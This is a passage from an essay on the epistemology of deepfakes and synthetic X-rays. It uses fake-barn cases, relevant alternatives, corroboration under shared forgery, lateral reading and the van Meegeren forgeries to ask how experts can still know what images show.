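People were less willing to say that Gerald knew about the house, but their average rating was still well above the midpoint of 3. Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether he had already passed many façades, and so had probably mistaken several of them for houses. Age did make a difference. Participants aged 30 or under gave almost the same average rating for the house (4.89) as for the cow (4.93), while those over 30 gave the house only 3.64 and the cow 5.34. Colaço and colleagues suggest that older people may be more averse to risk or have more experience of being wrong about things they thought they knew, but didn't test either explanation.

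In experiments, professional epistemologists also tend to say that people in such cases have knowledge. Gendler and Hawthorne (2005), in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns*, had already suggested that our concept of knowledge may never have consistently implied that Henry lacks knowledge. Zhao (2025) criticizes the safety condition itself in *Safety and Future Dependence*, arguing that either some knowledge is unsafe or the condition has an implausible consequence.

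Matthews hopes that people will be less willing to say that Derek knows than that Henry does, because the technology is real and readers have less to fill in for themselves. This is a reasonable guess, but he reports no test of it. Even if most people turned out to think Derek knows, a doctor who relied on his readings of the whole batch would still be wrong about nearly every patient.

### How near must the fakes be?

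Goldman asked whether Henry would still know if the only façades were in Sweden, or if there had once been a single façade in Sweden and there were none now. On one view he considered, the meaning of "know" fixes which alternatives are relevant in any situation. On the other, the meaning leaves this open, and what people count as relevant depends partly on how likely an alternative is, how similar it is to the actual situation and what they have just been talking about. For example, students who have just discussed Descartes's evil demon will take seriously possibilities that they would otherwise ignore. Goldman found the second view more attractive but left the question open.

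Physical distance matters little for digital files. Matthews describes twins, Adam and Casey, who have watched only genuine videos on YouTube. The recommendation system would offer Adam more genuine videos, but it would offer Casey deepfakes that she couldn't recognise. Matthews holds that Casey's true beliefs are unsafe, even though she hasn't yet seen a fake.

A fake can also be near before anyone has made it. Building a barn façade takes labour, so a district with no façades today will probably have none tomorrow. Anyone with a suitable image model can make a fake X-ray in moments, so its nearness depends on whether somebody has a reason to make one and a way to get it in front of the expert. If a radiologist watches a colleague take the X-ray and sees it appear on the screen, a fake is remote, no matter how many there are on the internet. If a claimant emails the X-ray to an insurer,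 a fake is near even if this insurer has never received one. Goldman's remarks about likelihood and similarity support this way of measuring distance, which makes the expert's knowledge depend on how the image reached her.

### Carlson's argument from underdetermination

Henry and Derek are both unaware of the fakes, and their beliefs seem reasonable even if they fall short of knowledge. Carlson argues that deepfakes threaten justification as well. He uses the underdetermination principle, under which evidence justifies a belief only if it supports that belief more strongly than it supports an incompatible alternative. For example, seeing a medium-sized black bird doesn't justify me in believing that it is a crow, because what I saw fits a raven just as well.

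Carlson applies the principle to a recording in which a politician seems to incriminate herself:

1. The recording justifies the belief that she said those things only if it supports that belief more strongly than it supports any incompatible alternative.
2. One such alternative is that the recording is a deepfake and she never said them.
3. You can't tell from the recording which is the case, so it doesn't support the belief more strongly than the alternative.
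4. The recording therefore doesn't justify the belief.

Carlson thinks the argument applies even when the recording is genuine, because it is enough that it might be fake and that you couldn't tell. Sceptics about the senses argue in the same way. They say that everything you see now is compatible with a powerful demon deceiving you, so your eyes don't justify your belief that you are in a room.

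The third premise is the doubtful one. "Supports more strongly" could mean "makes more probable". If it does, the premise is false where fakes are rare and true where they are common. In the earlier example of the accused ministers, viewers couldn't tell fake clips from genuine ones, yet most ministers in convincing clips were guilty when fakes were rare and innocent when fakes were common.

Carlson may instead mean that the recording, taken alone, fits both possibilities equally well. The premise is then true of any fake good enough to fool the viewer, however rare such fakes are, but the principle becomes too demanding. In a county with a thousand crows for every raven, a birdwatcher who sees a black bird surely has good reason to think it is a crow. But that reason comes partly from what she already knows about the local birds, because she can't tell how common ravens are just from looking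 at the bird. A viewer who trusts a recording because fakes are rare likewise relies on something she can't see in it.

The man in Barry Stroud's room of television sets, which Harris adapted to discuss sources, also faces this difficulty. Stroud used the room to illustrate scepticism about the senses, and Carlson thinks it describes our position towards distant places and people we have never met. Even if all the screens agree, the man needs independent information about how the pictures are connected with what is happening outside. A radiologist who checks a suspicious scan against other images in the same archive has the same problem if the hacker could have altered those too.

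Carlson sees two differences between his argument and traditional scepticism, and both make the problem more tractable. The first is that even the best deepfakes can, he holds, be exposed, whereas nothing could expose the sceptic's demon, because every possible observation fits the hypothesis that he exists. Exposing a deepfake may still cost too much or take too long. A damaging clip that appears the night before an election may change votes before anyone can establish whether it is genuine. Some synthetic images may become impossible to recognise by appearance, but an investigator can also question the person who supposedly made the recording, an option the demon's victim lacks. The second difference is that people can safely ignore the demon, since their lives would go on in the same way whether or not he existed, but they can't ignore forged evidence so easily.

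The second difference is that we control both our beliefs and the environment in which we form them. Nobody can reform a world run by a demon, but people built the internet and hospital archives and can change how they work. Carlson suggests, for example, that social media companies could demote repeated links to small clusters of sites, though he expects people to find ways around any such rule. Institutions have most of this control, because a radiologist can be more careful about what she believes but can't redesign the archive.

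### A radiologist who has heard of fakes, and one who hasn't

Suppose two radiologists, Ana and Ruth, look at a genuine X-ray that a claimant has sent to an insurer. Both see a fracture, and neither could recognise a good fake. Ana has never heard of synthetic X-rays, like most of the radiologists in Tordjman's study. Ruth has read that half of the X-rays this insurer receives from the claimant's clinic are fake.

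If knowledge requires safety, the two are in the same position, because both could equally easily have been shown a fake. Neither knows that the wrist is broken if she goes only by how the image looks. Ruth's reading did not increase the risk of being shown a fake. It would give her an advantage only if it led her to base her belief on something besides the image's appearance, such as a call to the clinic.

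Their justification differs, though, because what Ruth has read is an undercutting defeater. The X-ray looks as real to her as it does to Ana, just as the widgets in the factory still look red to a visitor who has heard about the lamps.

Pryor allows for this, because he holds that experience justifies a belief only when there is no evidence against it. Suppose the words "You are a brain in a vat" appeared across the bottom of your field of view. You would need to rule this out before you could be justified in trusting your eyes again, and you couldn't do so by relying on what you saw. Similarly, Ruth can't dismiss her doubt by pointing out that the fracture looks real, since it would also look real in a good fake.

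Pryor also requires a defeater to be ordinary evidence, of the kind that scientists and laypeople use. A philosophical argument that we might be deceived doesn't qualify. This gives him an answer to Carlson. The mere thought that any image might be a deepfake doesn't take away anyone's justification, but evidence that fakes are common in a particular place does, to a degree that depends on how common they are. If Ruth had read that one X-ray in 10,000 was fake, she could reasonably go on much as before. If she had read that half were fake, the look of the X-ray couldn't justify her in believing that the wrist was broken.

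Ana is better justified than Ruth because she knows less. This may seem wrong, but justification depends on what is reasonable for each of them to believe given what she has to go on, and Ana has no reason for doubt. This doesn't make her a better source for anyone else. A claims handler who has read the same figures as Ruth has the same defeater, and Ana's confidence gives him no reason to discount it. A warning can also make an expert's belief less justified without making her any better at recognising fakes. Matthews notes that when the radiologists in the CT-GAN study learned about the tampering, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours.

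### Liberals and conservatives

Some philosophers would say that even Ana's justification isn't immediate. Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, points out that beliefs based on evidence typically come with what he calls authenticity conditions. If you doubt that such a condition is met, you can't rationally hold the belief on that evidence alone. The first three rows below are Wright's examples, and the last applies the same pattern to the X-ray.

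| Evidence | Belief | Authenticity condition |
|---|---|---|
| Some animals look like zebras | They are zebras | They are not cleverly disguised mules |
| A wall looks red | It is red | It is not a white wall in red light |
| A stranger tells you something | What the stranger told you | The stranger is not likely to be untruthful |
| An X-ray file shows a fracture | The claimant's wrist is broken | The file is a recording of the claimant's wrist |

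Liberals, such as Pryor, hold that the evidence is enough as long as you have no reason to doubt the authenticity condition, even if you have never considered it. Conservatives, such as Wright, hold that the evidence cannot support the belief at all unless you have some prior reason to accept the condition. In Wright's example, you wake to a bright light outside the bedroom window. Whether the light is evidence of a setting full moon or of a parked car's headlight may depend on what you already know about the phase of the moon and the direction the room faces.

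Conservatives seem to risk scepticism, because nobody could collect evidence for every such condition in advance. Wright replies that we may be entitled to accept some of them without evidence, much as people in a welfare state receive benefits without having to work for them. His main concern is the assumption that there is a material world and that our senses broadly reveal it, which nobody could check without relying on the senses. It is harder to claim an entitlement to assume that a file came from a particular patient, because somebody could check by telephoning the clinic. A conservative may therefore say that Ana needs ordinary evidence about her files, and that she has it if her hospital's archive has proved reliable. An emailed file from an unfamiliar clinic comes with much less of that evidence.

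Liberals and conservatives disagree about Ana, who has never considered whether the file is genuine. But they agree that Ruth can't rely on the appearance of the X-ray alone once she has reason to doubt the authenticity condition. As news about synthetic images spreads, more experts will be in Ruth's position, so the dispute will make less difference to what they are justified in believing.

### Does the belief now depend on where the file came from?

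If Ruth calls the clinic and a technician convinces her that he took the X-ray of the claimant, she may again be justified in believing that the wrist is broken. Her justification could be mediate, resting on her belief about where the file came from, or the call could have just removed an obstacle to the justification she gets from looking.

The answer depends partly on which belief we mean. Pryor accepts that training may change what a person's experience directly represents, so that a painting might simply look expressionist to someone who has studied art. If this is right, or if Ransom is right about perceptual learning, then Ruth's content judgement, that the image shows a fracture, can be immediately justified. The news about fakes doesn't affect this judgement, because a fake shows a fracture too.

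Her belief about the claimant's wrist is more like another of Pryor's examples, in which a driver sees that his fuel gauge reads "E" and immediately believes that he is out of petrol. He doesn't consciously infer this, but his justification still depends on his being justified in believing that the gauge reads "E", and on what he knows about cars and gauges. If X-rays are like gauges, a radiologist's belief about a patient was always mediate. It depended on her having reason to think that the file came from the patient, even if she never thought about it. Synthetic X-rays weaken the reason she was relying on.

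Philosophers who think that we see things through photographs can reject the comparison. On their view, Ruth's belief about the wrist could be as immediate as a belief about a hand in front of her, at least until she learned about the fakes. They can say that the technician's word only removes her doubt, and that her belief is still based on the X-ray. Similarly, if the factory superintendent tells the visitor that the red lamps are off today, the visitor's belief that the widgets are red is based on how they look, not on anything the superintendent said about their colour.

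This position is coherent but less plausible when fakes are common. In the ministers example with common fakes, a convincing clip only doubled the odds of guilt. If a journalist then checked where each clip came from and exposed 29 out of every 30 fakes, the odds for the remaining clips would be 30 times higher again. The check contributes far more than the clip's appearance did, so it is odd to say that it merely removes an obstacle. Ruth also loses her justification if she discovers that the technician was lying, however clear the fracture looks. Whatever we call the structure of her justification, she is no better justified in what she believes about the wrist than in what she believes about where the file came from.

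Kriegel would say that this holds for all perception. In *The Limits of Experience*, he argues that experience never justifies a belief merely by how it feels, and that we also need justified background beliefs that experiences of that kind indicate the truth. A liberal about perceptual justification will find this too demanding for beliefs about hands and tables. It is much more plausible for images on a screen, since the same image could have come from an X-ray machine or been generated from a written description.

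The difference matters most when an expert has to defend her belief. Wright separates having a warrant for a belief from being in a position to claim one. If Ana's files happen to come from a reliable source, a reliabilist can say she has a warrant, even though she never asked about the source. But if a lawyer asks her how she knows the X-ray is of the claimant's wrist, she can only reply that it looks like a real X-ray, whereas Ruth can say who took it and how she found out.

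## Can background knowledge and corroboration replace what the eye has lost?

Ruth could say who took the X-ray because she had phoned the clinic, but she still couldn't tell it from a good fake by looking. Philosophers have long asked whether other evidence can make up for a person's inability to see a difference. Many start from an example in Dretske's *Epistemic operators* (1970).

### The painted mule

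You take your son to the zoo and see striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". You tell him they are zebras, and most people would say you know this. If they are zebras, they aren't mules the zoo has disguised as zebras. But Dretske thought you don't know that they aren't disguised mules, because your evidence is how the animals look, and disguised mules would look the same. He granted that the mule story isn't very plausible, but thought you could find it implausible without knowing it's false.

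Dretske therefore gave up the closure principle, which holds that anyone who knows one thing and competently deduces another from it knows the second too. Few philosophers have followed him, since his view would allow an expert witness to testify that she knows this is an X-ray of the claimant's wrist and then admit that she doesn't know whether it is a synthetic image.

Vogel, in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, replies that you do know the animals aren't mules, because you know that zoos generally exhibit real specimens and that disguising a mule would take a lot of effort. You also have no reason to think this zoo did so. He argues that you need this background even to know that the animals are zebras. Suppose you stop in ranch country and see a striped, horse-like animal in a pen. It looks as much like a zebra as the ones in the zoo, but Vogel doubts that you could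 know it is one, since nothing you know about the place makes a zebra more likely than an oddly coloured mule.

Pritchard explains the difference in *Relevant alternatives, perceptual knowledge and discrimination* by separating two kinds of support, an idea that Carter and Pritchard (2016) develop in *Perceptual Knowledge and Relevant Alternatives*. A zoologist who can tell a zebra from a disguised mule at a glance has *discriminating* support. An ordinary zoo visitor can't do this, but she knows that passing off a mule as a zebra would be pointless, expensive, easy to discover and likely to bring penalties. Together with the animal's appearance, this knowledge gives her *favouring* support, which makes it more reasonable to believe that the animal is a zebra than that it is a disguised mule. Carter and Pritchard hold that she can know on this basis that the animal isn't a mule.

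They don't require everyone to have such reasons. A child who has never thought of disguised mules can know by looking that the animal is a zebra, as long as the zoo is a normal one. But someone who has thought of the possibility, or ought to have, loses that knowledge unless she has a reason to dismiss it. She ought to have thought of it if, for example, she walked past a sign about mules without noticing it. Ana, the radiologist, had never heard of synthetic X-rays. If a competent radiologist ought to know about them by now, she too loses her knowledge unless she has a reason to dismiss the possibility that the X-ray is synthetic.

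### An expert who knows the patient

Suppose a patient comes to hospital with a swollen wrist after falling off a ladder. His X-ray shows a metal plate from an old operation, as his earlier X-rays do. He wants treatment, and nobody stands to gain from a false image. These facts are strong evidence that the X-ray is genuine, even though they don't help the radiologist see a difference between it and a good fake.

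The visitor's reasons for dismissing the mule don't carry over to an insurance claim. A forger stands to gain money, needs only a few minutes and may never be caught. Stine (1976) wrote that a disguised mule is not a relevant hypothesis "in zoos of integrity", but an insurer can't assume that kind of integrity. Carter and Pritchard accept that where a disguise might plausibly occur, favouring support isn't enough for perceptual knowledge, and a person needs to be able to see the difference. They also think that a specific reason for doubt calls for a specific answer. If a zoo employee tells you that the animal is a mule, it may not be enough to reply that zoos seldom disguise mules. Similarly, Ruth has read that half of this clinic's X-rays are fake, so she can't answer that doubt by saying that most claimants are honest.

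It is also unclear how much favouring support a person needs for knowledge. Echeverri calls this the sufficiency problem in *Perceptual Knowledge, Discrimination, and Closure*. Evidence can make one possibility more reasonable to believe than another without being good enough for knowledge. If Ruth's background knowledge makes an X-ray four times as likely to be genuine as fake, it favours the X-ray being genuine, but one such X-ray in five will still be fake.

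Some background knowledge is also too general to distinguish a real image from a fake. Vogel describes someone who remembers where he parked his car on a city street a few hours ago. We would normally say that he knows where his car is. Yet thieves steal hundreds of cars a day in large American cities, and many people feel he doesn't know that his hasn't been stolen. Vogel compares him to someone with a lottery ticket, whose reasons for expecting to lose apply equally to every other ticket, including the winner. A radiologist who relies only on the fact that one X-ray in 1,000 is fake is in the same position, since that statistic applies equally to the fake and the 999 real ones. The metal plate is better evidence because it concerns this particular patient.

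But a forger may also know about the plate. The attacker in the CT-GAN study altered the patient's own scan, so the unaltered parts still matched the patient's history. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, describe image generators that search the web before making a picture. Such a generator can put a real street sign or company emblem into a picture of an incident that never happened. Wu and colleagues therefore advise people to check separately whether the details are accurate and whether the event happened.

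A match with the patient's history is evidence only if a forger would probably have failed to produce it. If the forger has stolen the earlier X-rays, a matching plate is as likely in a fake as in a genuine image, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Ruth is better off knowing something that isn't in the record. Suppose the patient had the plate removed abroad last month and mentioned it only to his doctor. A genuine X-ray will then show no plate, but a forger who worked from the archive will probably have included one. Her advantage therefore depends mainly on what she knows about the patient that the forger doesn't.

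### Why looking harder at the same file isn't enough

An examiner who has doubts about a file might enlarge it, sharpen it or spend another day on it. The data-processing inequality shows how little this can achieve. Kamitani and Shirakawa use it for scientific images, and it applies to an X-ray in the same way. Information about the wrist reaches the examiner through a chain:

wrist → file → verdict

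If her verdict depends on the wrist only through the file, then

I(wrist; file) ≥ I(wrist; verdict),

where I is the mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Her verdict can't contain more information about the wrist than the file does. It will contain less if she overlooks something.

The same limit holds for likelihood ratios. Suppose no file is more than four times as likely to turn up if the wrist is broken as if it isn't. Then no verdict based on the file alone can have a ratio above 4, because a verdict's ratio is an average over all the files that lead to it. A quick glance might give a ratio of 2, and careful study might raise it to nearly 4. A second radiologist or a detection program might notice something the first reader missed, but neither can raise the ratio above 4 using the same file.

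Careful study can still be worth the time. Wang's radiologists recognised most of the fakes they had missed once they saw each one beside a real X-ray, so those files contained information they had failed to use. But an examiner can't know in advance how much is left to find, and a very good fake may contain almost nothing that gives it away.

A telephone call to the clinic isn't subject to this limit, because the technician's memory of the claimant's wrist doesn't come from the file. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that the inequality holds only while the chain is intact, and that information about the target can also enter from outside it. In their field this is usually a fault, as when researchers who already know the right answer use it to choose which result to report. For an insurer, outside information is the remedy, but someone has to keep track of where each piece came from. If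 Ruth hears about the fall from the ladder before she reads the X-ray, the story may influence her reading. If it does, a claims handler who adds her verdict to the claimant's story will count the story twice. She should therefore read the image first, write down her opinion, and only then consider the background. This is compatible with Mousist's advice to keep case information from forensic examiners, and it still makes use of what Ruth knows.

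### A check that a fake cannot cheaply pass

Some new sources of information aren't worth having, because a claimant who forged an X-ray can also supply a friend who says he saw the accident. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend an independent verifier that a fake can't easily pass, which they call an oracle, and they list five ways to make one. The examples here apply these methods to the insurance claim.

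- *Soundness:* Passing the check logically guarantees the claim, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof. No check on a wrist is as strong as this.
- *Freshness:* The check uses something the forger couldn't prepare for, such as a question the insurer has never asked before.
- *External grounding:* The result depends on physical facts outside the forger's control. A doctor whom the insurer chooses could X-ray the wrist again.
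- *Exhibits:* The claimant must produce things that other people can inspect, such as the original file and the appointment record, and not just a convincing picture.
- *Cost:* Faking a pass costs more than being honest.

Digital signatures and laboratory tests are attempts to build checks of this kind.

Kamitani and Shirakawa consider it essential that a forger can't test his fakes against the check while he is improving them. If he can try as often as he likes, he will learn to pass it, just as a generator learns to get past a discriminator. An insurer's website that instantly accepts or rejects each uploaded X-ray would give him this practice. He would learn much less from an insurer that replies a week later and doesn't say which check a claim failed.

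Even a good check may establish something slightly different from what was claimed. A new X-ray can show that the claimant's wrist is broken now, but the insurer would need other evidence that it broke on the day he says it did.

### The argument from coincidence

Scientists have long used a second source of information to test what an instrument shows. In *Microscopes*, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes small dots, which biologists call dense bodies, that appear in blood platelets under a low-powered electron microscope. The dots might have been real parts of the cell or products of the microscope.

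To find out whether dots seen in platelets under an electron microscope were real, researchers fixed slices of platelet to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with the electron microscope, then stained them and examined them under a fluorescence microscope. The same dots appeared in the same arrangement within a given square, such as the one marked P. An electron microscope records electrons that pass through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope records light given off by the stained material. Hacking argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated physical processes repeatedly produced the same false pattern. His mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots weren't real, but gave up the idea within five minutes of examining the finished pictures.

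The argument doesn't require a correct theory of either instrument. Hacking reports that scientists once thought a field emission microscope showed something like the shadows of molecules. They later decided that the images came from diffraction instead, but continued to trust them. Likewise, a claims handler doesn't need to understand X-ray machines, only to have good grounds for thinking that his sources would go wrong for different reasons.

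Forgery makes this harder to establish. Nobody arranges for different microscopes to show the same dots, so their agreement is either a coincidence or a sign that the dots are real. When a forger may be at work, somebody may also have made the items agree. An X-ray, a discharge letter and a photograph of a plaster cast normally come from different processes, but one person can now make all three with one program. According to Wu and colleagues, Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and can keep five characters consistent from one picture to the next. They conclude that pictures made from the same references only weakly corroborate one another. Matching still pictures are therefore no longer as convincing as the two videos of Corey Lewandowski were in 2016.

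### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied the same problem with human witnesses. C. I. Lewis claimed that agreement between independent pieces of evidence, which he called congruence, raises the probability of the conclusion, but only if each piece has some credibility of its own. Olsson and Shogenji (2004) examine both parts of this claim in *Can we trust our memories?*

A theft with 100 equally likely suspects illustrates both claims. Suppose each witness has a 10% chance of having seen the thief, and otherwise names one of the 100 at random. If one witness names Jones, the probability that Jones did it rises from 1% to about 11%. If a second witness independently names him, it rises to about 60%, and a third raises it to about 95%. None of the witnesses is reliable, but they are unlikely to have all picked the same innocent person by luck. If none of them saw anything and all are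 guessing, the probability stays at 1% even if ten of them name Jones. If only one witness had the 10% chance of seeing the thief and the others repeat what he said, it stays at about 11%.

A review of Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Lewis and Laurence BonJour both used witnesses like these to defend our everyday beliefs. Olsson shows that the argument depends on each witness having some credibility. Likewise, if an examiner accepts fakes as readily as genuine pictures, each picture is like a witness who is guessing, so a hundred consistent pictures give her no more evidence than one.

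In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann say that three things affect whether we should believe a set of reports: how reliable the sources are, how well the reports fit our background beliefs, and how well they fit together. They prove that, on certain assumptions, no ranking of sets of reports by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent set deserves more belief, even when everything else is equal. A forger's documents may well be more consistent than genuine ones, since real hospital records contain misspelt names and wrong dates, so a claims handler who trusts the most consistent file could end up favouring forgers.

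### One forger behind three items

Suppose an X-ray, a discharge letter and a photograph of a cast all support a claim. For simplicity, assume that each is certain to turn up if the claim is true and has a 10% chance of turning up if the claim is false. If they are independent, all three will turn up for a false claim with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000.

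Now add a 2% chance that, if the claim is false, a single forger made all three. The probability of seeing them all for a false claim becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

and the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 48. More items of the same kind make almost no difference.

| Items that agree | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 2% chance of one forger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.5 |
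| 2 | 100 | 34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 5 | 100,000 | just under 50 |
| 10 | 10 billion | just under 50 |

The ratio can't exceed 50 (1 divided by 0.02), because the probability of seeing all the items if the claim is false can't fall below 0.02. If the odds that the claim was true were 1 to 10 before anyone saw the evidence, three independent items would make it about 99% likely to be true. With the possible forger, they make it about 83% likely, and a thousand more items would still leave it at about 83%. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe the same effect in research, where results that share a model or a shortcut count as fewer results than they seem to.

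For an insurer, 2% is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a single forger *given that the claim is false*, because someone who makes a false claim has a strong reason to forge the paperwork. If half of false claims come with a complete set of forged documents, the ratio can't rise above 2, however many documents the claimant sends.

The insurer gains much more from an item the forger doesn't control. Suppose it finds the clinic's number itself and calls the technician, and there is a 10% chance that he would wrongly confirm a false claim, whether or not somebody forged the documents. With the original 2% chance of a forger, adding this call to the three items raises the ratio from 48 to about 477. A fourth item that the forger could have made would raise it only to about 50, even though it would be as reliable as the call if there were no forger.

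This model overestimates the forger because it assumes that he never makes mistakes. Each extra document gives him another chance to contradict himself, especially if he didn't expect to need it. Asking for more documents can therefore be useful, but mainly when the request surprises him and someone compares the documents carefully.

### Fact-checkers and historians

Looking for evidence outside the item is a skill, and academic training in judging sources doesn't guarantee it. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on the sites of two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics had 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, with an estimated 200 to 500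 members, had split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, participants tried to find out who was behind minimumwage.com. The site was presented as the project of a non-profit research institute, but a public relations firm that lobbied for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
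| Score for the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Score for the Academy's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Score for minimumwage.com, before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Average time to find the institute behind minimumwage.com | 51 seconds | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |

Most historians and students read down the page and judged it by its logo, layout or scientific appearance. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the references at the bottom of the College's article, and several took them as a sign that it was trustworthy, although the College had written the references too. The fact-checkers read laterally, meaning they soon left the page and opened new browser tabs to see what other people said about the organisation. One left the College's page after eight seconds. Another got her best evidence from a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute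 behind minimumwage.com and had seen no sign that it had an office there.

The historians were working outside their subject, so the study doesn't show that they are poor judges of historical documents. The tasks also suited the fact-checkers, who spend much of their working time vetting information online. The groups were small, though the differences between them were very large.

Later studies give mixed support for teaching the method to everyone. *Lateral reading* (2021), which Wineburg co-wrote, reported that college students evaluated websites better after an online course taught them fact-checkers' strategies. But *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found that searching online can make people more likely to believe false stories. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports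 that 3,006 people rated recent news stories, and that those whom the researchers encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false claim as true. Four repetitions gave consistent results. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, but it did not consistently do so for true stories from mainstream sources.

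The two sets of results are compatible, because fact-checkers open another tab and also select which search results to read. The fact-checker who found the reporter's account skipped the first four results and chose the fifth. One of the historians also tried to read laterally, but she typed the site's name in a way that returned only pages by the organisation she was investigating, so the search gave her no independent source.

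All these studies either examined pages written by people or used searches from before convincing synthetic sites were easy to make. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026), in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, warn that the websites, documents, public records and telephone voices reporters use for checking can now be fabricated too. AI can cheaply produce a working website for an organisation, with false records and a plausible history for its web address. The pages in six open tabs may therefore have the same author, and the calculation about the shared forger applies to them too. A checker needs at least one source she had reason to trust before the question came up, or a way to find out for herself.

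### What a domain expert can still add

Suppose Ruth and the claims handler have the same X-ray and the same access to records. The handler is as able as Ruth to check that the clinic exists, call it and ask whether the claimant was there that day. The fact-checkers' results suggest he may do it better if he investigates fraud for a living. Her medical training gives her no advantage in finding out who sent a file or whether someone kept an appointment.

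Ruth does have an advantage in recognising what a piece of evidence means. Carter and Pritchard discuss an example from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer in which a professor shows a student a goldfinch and asks whether it is a goldfinch or a canary. The student can see that its wings are black, but doesn't know that this distinguishes goldfinches from canaries, so he can't use what he sees to answer. Similarly, the handler might notice that the claimant sent only one X-ray and think nothing of it. Ruth knows that hospitals normally X-ray an injured wrist from at least two angles, so she would ask for the other image.

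She also knows what else to expect if the claim is true. A broken wrist usually shows signs of healing after several weeks, so a new X-ray should show a fracture at roughly the right stage. Knowing this would help her judge when the bone broke, which the new X-ray couldn't show by itself. The forger can fake images of a healing bone, but he can't easily change the claimant's wrist before the insurer's doctor examines it.

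A novice could follow all this once Ruth had explained it. If she says only that an X-ray looks real, the handler has to take her word for it, but if she says there should be a second image and signs of healing, he can ask the clinic for the image and arrange the examination himself. He still depends on her to know what to ask for and to read the new X-ray. Reading it requires a content judgement, which she was trained to make, and nobody has to guess where the image came from.

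## Can physical tests and records of origin do what looking cannot?

In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, examined *The Supper at Emmaus*, a recent forgery by the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, and declared it Johannes Vermeer's masterpiece. Writing in the *Burlington Magazine*, he mentioned the signature and the characteristic dots of paint on the bread, but said he needed neither to be convinced. A museum in Rotterdam bought the picture.

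Van Meegeren had prepared for the tests he expected. He used an old canvas and pigments that Vermeer could have bought. Oil paint takes decades to harden fully, and until then alcohol softens it, so he mixed his paint with a synthetic resin and baked the picture. In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested him for selling another "Vermeer" to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. He confessed to forgery, a lesser crime than selling a national treasure to the enemy, and painted one more fake under guard to prove he could. Chemists then found the resin in his paintings, a phenol-formaldehyde plastic that didn't go on sale until the twentieth century.

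A few experts still believed that the *Emmaus* was genuine. In 1968 Bernard Keisch of Carnegie Mellon University published measurements of the radioactivity in its white lead paint. Lead ore contains radium-226, which decays through several steps into lead-210, and in the ore the two decay at the same rate. Smelting removes most of the radium but leaves the lead-210 in the metal. The extra lead-210 then halves every 22 years, until the only lead-210 left is the small amount that the remaining radium keeps producing. In a painting from Vermeer's time, the two rates should therefore be nearly equal again.

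Keisch measured the lead-210 through one of its decay products. In Vermeer's *Lacemaker*, he found 1.5 decays per minute per gram of lead for lead-210 and 1.4 for radium. In the *Emmaus*, the figures were 8.5 and 0.8. If the *Emmaus* were 300 years old, the excess of 7.7 would have halved more than 13 times, so it would have started at about 98,000, which is implausibly high for lead ore. Van Meegeren died in 1947, long before this test existed, so he couldn't have prepared for it.

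### Learning to see the fakes

The philosopher Nelson Goodman observed in *Languages of Art* (1968) that once people knew van Meegeren's forgeries as a group, the fakes became easy to spot, and even fairly knowledgeable laypeople wondered how any expert could have been fooled. He argued that experts judge a new picture by comparing it with those they already accept as Vermeers. Each forgery they accepted joined that set and made the next one look more like a Vermeer. After the confession, experts removed the forgeries from the set and could compare any new picture with known van Meegerens as well as known Vermeers.

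Experts can therefore recover from a good forgery in two ways, by finding a new kind of test or by retraining the eye. Retraining fits Ransom's account of perceptual learning, since the experts now had correctly labelled examples. But they needed a confession and chemical tests to get those labels, because they had misclassified the forgeries by looking.

Retraining also worked well because one man with his own habits had painted all the fakes, and he had stopped. Generative models, by contrast, keep changing. UCLA Faculty Association's *Fake?* (2026) reproduces part of a *New York Times* profile of Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In a lecture there, Farid says fakes from the war in Ukraine were fairly easy to identify, with discoloured explosions and misshapen buildings. He says those from Gaza were much better, and that by the start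 of the Iran war in 2026, short synthetic clips were essentially indistinguishable from real video. Learning to look for discoloured explosions would not have helped anyone identify the newer fakes, which no longer had that fault.

New tests are also harder to devise for files than for paintings. The lead in a painting decays at a rate no forger can alter, but nothing in a file ages, a copy is identical to the original, and software can give a file any date. Sometimes an investigator can test the thing depicted, as when an insurer's doctor X-rays a claimant's wrist again. Otherwise, examiners must rely on the traces that light, cameras and software leave in the file.

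### Shadows, noise and compression

During the 2004 US presidential election, a composite of two photographs circulated that showed the candidate John Kerry beside the actress Jane Fonda at a protest against the Vietnam War. According to Longreads (2026), Farid reasoned that people photographed separately would usually be lit differently, and he began asking whether a picture was consistent with the physics of a real scene.

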